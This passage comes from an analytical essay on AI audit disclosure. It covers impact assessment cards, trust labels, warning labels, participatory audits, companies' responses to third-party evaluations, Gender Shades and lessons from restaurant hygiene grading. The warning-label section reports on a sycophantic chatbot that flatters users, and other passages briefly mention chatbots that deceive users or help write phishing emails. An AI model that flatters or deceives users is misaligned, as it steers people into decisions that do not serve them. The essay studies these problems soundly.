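Bogucka and colleagues went further and asked people to use what they had read. Their Impact Assessment Card is a single page that lists a system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards, data and accuracy, and an address for complaints. They tested it on 235 people in the US: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each person read the card for one supermarket system and a full report for another. One system recognized customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read license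 plates in the parking lot. After reading each document, they wrote an email supporting or opposing the system.

| Readers | Email rating with the report (1 to 5) | Email rating with the card | Time with the report | Time with the card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.9 | 2.9 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |
| Developers | 2.2 | 3.5 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.3 | 3.6 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |

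Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails than developers who had the full report. The public wrote to the supermarket and the developers to an ethics committee, so their tasks differed slightly, but the result suggests that format can matter more than expertise. One member of the public wrote that reading the report "felt like I needed higher education".

The ratings warrant caution. Two of the card's creators gave them, although they did not know which document each person had read. They rewarded emails for giving a clear recommendation and for covering risks and safeguards, which the card lists side by side, so someone could do well by working through its headings. An email could also get a 5 whether it supported or opposed the system, because the study had no right answer. The study shows that people find and use information faster with a card, which is valuable, but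 it can't show that they reach better decisions.

The rating for the public was still only 2.9 out of 5 with the card. Its language suits readers of 16 or 17, which is harder than many public bodies aim for, so it could probably be simpler. But a developer suspected that something was missing from the big picture, and others wanted more detail. The card links to the full report, which is a reasonable answer to them.

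Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 people about an even shorter format. Their labels look like the energy labels on European appliances and grade a model on its performance and energy use. One interviewee said it was like shopping for a washing machine. The interviewees generally liked how simple the labels were, though some misunderstood parts of them.

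This is good evidence about what people who work with AI want, but we can learn very little about the public from it. Eleven of the 16 interviewees had built or trained AI models themselves, and only one was a beginner. The researchers also invited complete novices, but none applied. Five interviewees had worked with at least one of the researchers, who acknowledge that this might have introduced bias.

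### A label can raise trust without any results

Certification labels are even simpler than cards, and experiments on them mostly measure trust. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to choose whom to interview. The system was the same for everyone, but only some people saw a "Trustworthy AI" label with a short explanation of what it meant.

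In the first study, with 128 people, the label raised trust in MyJob's competence by about one point on a seven-point scale and willingness to use it by 1.1 points. In the second, with 232 people, the same kind of label raised trust by 2.1 points and willingness by 2.2. A more detailed label, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, raised trust by about half a point more than the simple one.

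The detailed label described what MyJob had supposedly been tested on, but not how well it had done on any of the seven requirements. People still trusted MyJob more after reading the label. De Almeida and colleagues consider this a success because they want labels to encourage people to use trustworthy systems. But a label on a biased system would probably have had the same effect, since participants had no way to tell the difference. The researchers didn't test whether a bad result would have discouraged people, so the experiment doesn't show that people ignore results when they have them.

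Both groups were mostly young people in Germany whom the researchers reached through social media and direct messages. The effect was also about twice as large in the second study as in the first, so its true size is uncertain. A third study, with people in the UK, found that participants trusted unlabeled systems less after seeing a labeled one. If certification is cheap and lenient, this loss of trust would hurt a careful vendor that hadn't bought a label. It might push vendors to get their systems tested if certification is strict.

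Other experiments have found weaker effects. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally made no difference to people's trust in an AI system, but raised it among people who trusted the organization behind the seal. This is fairly sensible, since most people can judge a familiar organization better than they can judge a test. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but understood these seals least.

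The results may be mixed because a label can't do much to increase trust in a system people already trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which reviews this research, describes the idea as a "tipping point" above which labels stop increasing trust. People tend to be suspicious of hiring software, which could be why a label helped MyJob so much. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, also found that labels had a stronger effect when more was at stake, which is when undeserved trust does the most damage.

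In interviews, Scharowski et al. found that labels could ease people's worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about how well the AI works were harder to address. An applicant who fears a wrong rejection is right not to take much comfort from a label unless it gives an error rate.

A single word can change how people see a system. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) reports an experiment in which 478 people read guidelines for AI in cars that called it either "trustworthy" or "reliable". Those who read "trustworthy" thought the technology would be easier to use and saw it as more benevolent, but the wording did not significantly change their judgments of three specific scenarios. A car's software has no goodwill toward its passengers, so "reliable" is the better word for a label, preferably with a number showing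 how reliable the system is.

### Warnings change opinions more than behavior

Warning labels might reduce the excess trust that positive labels can create. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested this on 2,610 people using a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter its users and agree with them. Participants saw no label, a notice that they were dealing with an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

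The plain AI notice made no measurable difference. The two warnings had small effects. People who saw them trusted the chatbot less, considered it less objective and felt less inclined to use it again. The largest effect was on trust. If we randomly picked one person who had seen the warning and one who had seen no label, the first would trust the chatbot less about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

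The warnings had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice, and people felt just as understood and cared for as without them. This shows why researchers should measure decisions separately from trust. If they had measured only trust, the warnings would have looked like a modest success, but people who trust a flattering chatbot slightly less and still follow its advice are not much better protected.

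I doubt that a developer can deal with a bad finding in a system card by adding a warning to the product. If tests show that a model flatters people into bad decisions, retraining it is likely to help them more than warning them.

None of these experiments asked ordinary people to find and use a result in a system card for a current model, though this would be easy to do. OpenAI could show 500 people the safety overview for its next model and ask them four or five questions, such as whether a result applies to the version they can use and whether the testers had turned off any safeguards. If most people answered wrongly, OpenAI could rewrite the overview and test it again before release. This would cost very little compared with the safety tests.

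### Involving people before the audit is finished

Better writing can't help if the auditors never tested what readers care about. Researchers at several UK universities have therefore tried involving people without AI expertise in audits. University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) describes workshops in which 17 people, including patient representatives, teachers and parents, examined two real tools. The participants were potential users of the tools or people whom their decisions might affect.

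One tool, SPARRA, helps Scotland's health service predict who will need hospital treatment in the next year. The other, a prototype called the School Attachment Monitor, analyzes the speech of children aged five to nine to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers. The researchers asked participants to identify each tool's possible effects, suggest how to measure them, and help design tools for future audits.

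Participants easily found potential problems, including some that the developers didn't seem to have considered. They wanted to know who was running the audit and what the AI was for. The researchers had concentrated on harms, but participants also wanted to record benefits. They found "pass" and "fail" too restrictive and asked for a third option for effects that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

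They had much more trouble deciding how to measure effects than identifying them. A parent may realize that a tool could misjudge a shy child but not know how many children to test or what error rate to accept. Step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier measurements helped. These findings suggest that affected people should choose the questions and specialists should design the tests. For instance, a parent helping to audit the career chatbot Career Scoops might well have asked whether it recommended different careers to girls than to boys.

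One of the researchers, Patrizia Di Campli San Vito, argues that involving a diverse group from the start makes an application "much safer and more reliable". The workshops don't establish this, because 17 people looked at two tools and nobody compared the results with an ordinary audit's. In a fair test, two teams would audit the same tool, one with affected people and one without, and researchers would compare how many of the problems that later turned up in use each team had found. They would also have to measure the time and support each audit took, since the workshop participants needed a lot of support, and an audit that takes twice as long may come too late to change the product.

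## Whether publication changes what companies and readers do

Publishing an audit finding helps people only if someone acts on it. Readers may act on it themselves, as when an applicant over fifty learns that a warehouse's hiring software marks down older people and asks for a human review. Or the vendor may fix the software because customers, journalists or regulators are watching. A fix would help every later applicant over fifty, including those who never heard of the audit, so it matters most when people have little choice about which systems they deal with.

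### How often AI companies respond in public

For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that AI companies act on what outsiders find. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published on leading AI models between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings.

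| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard by developers' own published standards | 211 |
| Those that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Those with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |
| Those without one | 154 (86% of 179) |

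A company's statement counted as a response only if it was public, described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding. A promise to take the problem seriously would not count.

Suppose an evaluator shows that a chatbot helps people write convincing phishing emails. The company retrains the model within a week and mentions only "safety improvements" in its release notes. By the study's definition, the company hasn't responded. Companies have several reasons to fix problems quietly. An announcement might draw attackers to customers who still use the old version, or give a plaintiff's lawyer an admission to quote. The company may also have known about the problem already and see no reason to credit anyone else.

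The 86% is the share of findings without a visible response, and the share that companies ignored could be much lower. If companies quietly fixed half of those 154 findings, they took no action on 77 of the 179, or 43%. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share. The count of responses could also be too high, because the definition doesn't require evidence that an announced measure worked. The data also cover only findings that evaluators published, and developers and evaluators are still arguing over what evaluators can publish.

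Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on these reports. A bank that uses the chatbot can't tell an unannounced fix from no fix, much as outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from a violator in cases of null compliance. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes that companies publish test results for each model both with and without its safety measures. If they repeated this after major updates, the bank could see whether the safeguards had improved, even if the release notes omitted the change. Outsiders would have trouble checking the results for models without safety measures, though, because government agencies and independent evaluators have mostly tested models with those measures in place.

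Governments did little more than companies did, at least visibly. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and that only one of these cases involved binding action.

### Gender Shades and the second audit

The most famous AI audit, Gender Shades, shows that companies sometimes respond quickly. In the study, published in February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, could tell whether the person in a photo was a man or a woman. They used photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rate was below 1% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

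Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies from the first audit released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini describe the improvement for darker-skinned women as a 17.7% to 30.4% reduction in error. These figures are percentage points, but a reader could easily mistake them for relative reductions. Microsoft's error rate for this group fell by about 19 points, which eliminated more than nine in ten of its errors.

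Naming a company probably makes it improve, but the much worse results of the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The first audit didn't test either company, so they may also have improved from an even worse start. The second audit used the same photos as the first, which companies could have used to tune their software. IBM's own test of its new version found an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women. The second audit found 17%, and without it the public would have had only IBM's figure.

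Few of the people whose faces the software misjudged probably read the paper, but the companies responded anyway. It probably helped that the audit produced a simple number for each company, that other researchers could repeat the test, and that the companies could improve their numbers by training on more varied faces. A finding that a chatbot sometimes deceives its users has none of these advantages.

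The improvement was also narrow. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on 189 algorithms, from 99 developers, that check whether two photos show the same person. Many of the algorithms falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Gender Shades had not tested this task, so the companies' improvement after that audit was little evidence of how well they did on it. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition in 2020, Amazon suspended police use of its product the same year, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its feature for guessing gender. The audit may have contributed to these decisions, but the first two came during nationwide protests against police violence, which were surely a bigger influence.

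### What restaurant grades did in Los Angeles

Gender Shades is one audit of a few companies. Researchers have much more data on restaurant hygiene grades, which many people cite as proof that simple disclosure works. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to display a letter grade in the window, and the ordinance took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had already been visiting restaurants for years, so the main change was that diners could now see the results.

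Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspections with the sales of 13,544 restaurants. Before restaurants displayed hygiene grades, their inspection scores had no effect on revenue. Afterward, an A brought in 5% more than a B. Inspection scores also rose, though inspectors might have become more lenient. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie used hospital records to estimate that the grades had cut hospitalizations for food-borne illness by 20%. They calculated that diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole drop, so the restaurants themselves must have become cleaner.

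Later research weakened the evidence for the hospital result. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history hit the south of the state before grading began. The end of such an outbreak can make grading look effective even if it had no effect. For example, if a region normally has 100 hospitalizations a year and an outbreak raises the number to 125, the return to 100 is a 20% fall that requires no improvement in restaurant hygiene.

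They tested this by applying the same method to other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None of them had changed their restaurant grading, yet the method found the same "effect." An earlier version of the paper, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* (2017), used hospital records from 1983 to 2009 to show that a few outbreaks caused the vast majority of hospitalizations. A study of only a few years can therefore find an effect by chance. But when the researchers corrected for this, their tests could no longer detect even fairly large effects, so the results don't show that the grades had no effect.

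In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion for California as a whole. They concede that the drop in Los Angeles is clear only when compared with central and northern California, and is statistically insignificant when compared with the rest of southern California. They suggest that the grades may also have led restaurants in neighboring counties to improve. This is hard to test, because an outbreak that ended across the whole region would produce the same pattern. The 20% figure is too uncertain to support a claim about AI labels.

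### Later evidence from other cities

Some later studies are more encouraging. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, found that after New York City introduced letter grades, its salmonella rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. Something else in the city could have changed at the same time, but the study covers the five years before grading began and the five years after.

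Publishing hygiene information on the review site Yelp affected both readers and restaurants. For *Digitizing Disclosure* (2020), Dai and Luca worked with Yelp and San Francisco to show hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. According to a conference version of the paper, this reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced those intentions by another 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one.

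Louisville, Kentucky, already posted restaurant inspection scores on its website when it announced in 2013 that it would also provide them to Yelp. *The Effect of Information Salience on Product Quality* (Makofske 2020) estimates that inspectors then took 9% to 14% fewer points off independent restaurants' scores than they otherwise would have. The city had disclosed no new information but had put the scores where people choose a restaurant. New York's hiring audits are at least as hard to come across as the Louisville scores were before the change. Putting the impact ratios in the job advertisement would cost almost nothing and might do more than adding figures to a page that applicants never open.

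A prominent grade can still measure the wrong thing. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) examined 167,574 inspections in Tennessee and found that restaurants with outbreaks of food-borne disease had about the same average scores as restaurants without them. None of the 12 most commonly cited violations was a critical hazard. Individual inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92, so a restaurant's score depended partly on who inspected it. The Transparency Policy Project notes similar inconsistencies in New York and grade inflation in San Diego. A restaurant can improve a grade like this without making its food safer, and a developer can similarly improve a bias score without making its model fairer to job applicants.

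*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade in Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants could choose whether to post. In theory, all but the worst should want to post, because customers will assume that a restaurant without a grade has something to hide. Restaurants with bad results were generally less likely to post, but the very best A restaurants also posted less often than weaker A restaurants, perhaps because they felt they had nothing to prove. Customers therefore can't safely assume the worst about a restaurant without a grade, and the same goes for an AI developer that leaves a test out of its system card.

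### Reading on other people's behalf

Most diners see a restaurant's letter grade and never read the inspection report, which someone else has read for them. Intermediaries such as journalists, regulators, unions and consumer groups could likewise read AI audits for non-specialists.

A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another but has interests of its own, like a builder who saves money on pipes the owner will never see. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that companies and agencies that use algorithms to make important decisions are in a similar position toward the public. A vendor may save money by testing its hiring software badly, then call the details a trade secret so that nobody finds out.

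They call public disclosure the "gold standard". But some material, such as partly redacted computer code, is useless to most people, and some would mainly help competitors. They would still start with public disclosure, but for this material they would add expert audiences, including independent auditors, government agencies and courts that keep the evidence confidential.

Companies also argue that applicants would use published details to cheat. Cofone and Strandburg think this is rarely a good reason for secrecy. An applicant can't change a characteristic such as age to get a better result. Highly accurate software is usually hard to fool, and software that is often wrong isn't worth protecting, because an applicant who adapts to it may be correcting a mistake instead of cheating. The concern is most serious for software of middling quality, but even then a company can usually publish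 the software's error rates without showing applicants how to cheat.

Adding an intermediary can create another principal-agent problem, because the intermediary has its own interests. There are already signs of this in AI. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and developers funded some of the organizations that evaluated them. Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes an expert who says companies provide access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

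Publicity creates a different bias. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that findings about new and frightening abilities do well with journalists and on social media, which pushes evaluators toward dramatic tests. The public may then hear a lot about a model that can hack a network and very little about biased hiring software, a skew that also affects incident databases built from the news.

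Finance deals with some of these problems by overseeing its auditors. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that auditors often audit one another and that in some industries government bodies, such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States, oversee them. Cofone and Strandburg suggest matching the intermediary to the job. A government agency makes most sense for checking private companies. An auditor's funding needs attention, and a union might owe the workers it represents a legal duty of loyalty.

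### Whether anyone else needs to read the report

If intermediaries are competent and honest, perhaps most people don't need to read audits. Airline passengers are safer because engineers study crash investigations, even though the passengers themselves don't. Gender Shades also fits this view, since a few researchers found the problem, reporters publicized it and the companies changed their software.

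Skilled researchers have studied New York's hiring audits closely, but the law requiring them is weak and the city rarely enforces it. A capable reader of an audit can tell the public that a tool has a problem but can't make the employer stop using it.

Some decisions also can't be left to a representative. A union can read the 120-page report on the warehouse software and negotiate with the employer, but it can't decide for each applicant whether to ask for a human review. Applicants have to know that software was involved while they can still ask for one. A patient deciding whether to get a second opinion is in the same position. The claim is right about long reports, since almost nobody outside the relevant professions needs to read the full audit. It is wrong about short notices, because the people affected need the two or three sentences that bear on their own choice. The intermediary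 can help make sure those sentences are accurate.

### When a bad result has no consequences

Some critics think that publishing test results makes things worse by taking the place of regulation. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay mainly about the risk of human extinction, argues that organizations that test AI models have reversed the burden of proof. Developers can carry on until an outsider shows that a model is dangerous, when they should have to show that it is safe. The essay quotes the UK AI Security Institute's statement that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. A politician reluctant to regulate can still point to the evaluations as evidence that someone is dealing with the problem.

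There is some evidence for this criticism. Casper and colleagues found just one case of binding action. The Future of Life Institute publicly grades AI companies from A+ to F, yet Axios headlined its July 2026 report on the grades *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. The grades didn't prevent the retreat, although companies might have retreated further without them.

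Los Angeles introduced letter grades in restaurant windows, which supplemented an existing minimum hygiene standard. New York's hiring law, by contrast, makes employers publish impact ratios but sets no minimum ratio.

A law can attach consequences to what companies disclose. For example, Cofone and Strandburg propose requiring companies to publish their systems' error rates and the outcomes for different groups. A large disparity would create a presumption that something is wrong. A company that couldn't rebut it by justifying the disparity would have to disclose more, to the public or to an expert body.

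Suppose the warehouse software wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants over fifty and 15% of qualified younger ones. Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, the employer and vendor would have to explain the gap. An older applicant would not have to prove discrimination, which is nearly impossible from the outside. If the employer and vendor hadn't measured the error rates, the missing figures would count against them. Cofone and Strandburg also suggest that regulators might ban the software until the vendor supplied the figures.

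Under the proposal, a marked difference in how many people the software rejected from each group would be enough to start the process. The vendor and employer can count those rejections even though they often can't know how many rejected applicants were qualified, since those applicants never got to do the job. The harder problems are deciding how large that difference must be and making sure an agency has enough staff to read the explanations. New York's experience suggests that adequate staffing can't be assumed.

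The size of the penalty also matters. Cen and Alur list maximum penalties of $1,500 per violation under New York's audit law and 6% of worldwide annual revenue for platforms that break the EU's Digital Services Act. A large company can ignore New York's penalty unless it commits many violations, but it can't ignore the EU's.

Error rates for different groups don't help much when an audit finds that a model can break into a company's network. For findings like this, Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modeled on those used in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. In US aviation, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board can't order anyone to adopt its safety recommendations, but the transportation secretary must answer those addressed to the Department of Transportation within 90 days and give reasons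 for refusing any of them.

An AI law could similarly give developers 90 days to answer any serious finding from a qualified outside evaluator. In a public reply, the developer would have to say that it had fixed the problem, give a date by which it would, or explain why it disagreed. It could keep the details of an unfixed flaw confidential. A developer could still refuse to fix anything, so regulators would need the power to act on the worst cases. But customers would know which findings the developer had rejected, and researchers would no longer have to guess how many of the 154 non-responses were unannounced fixes.
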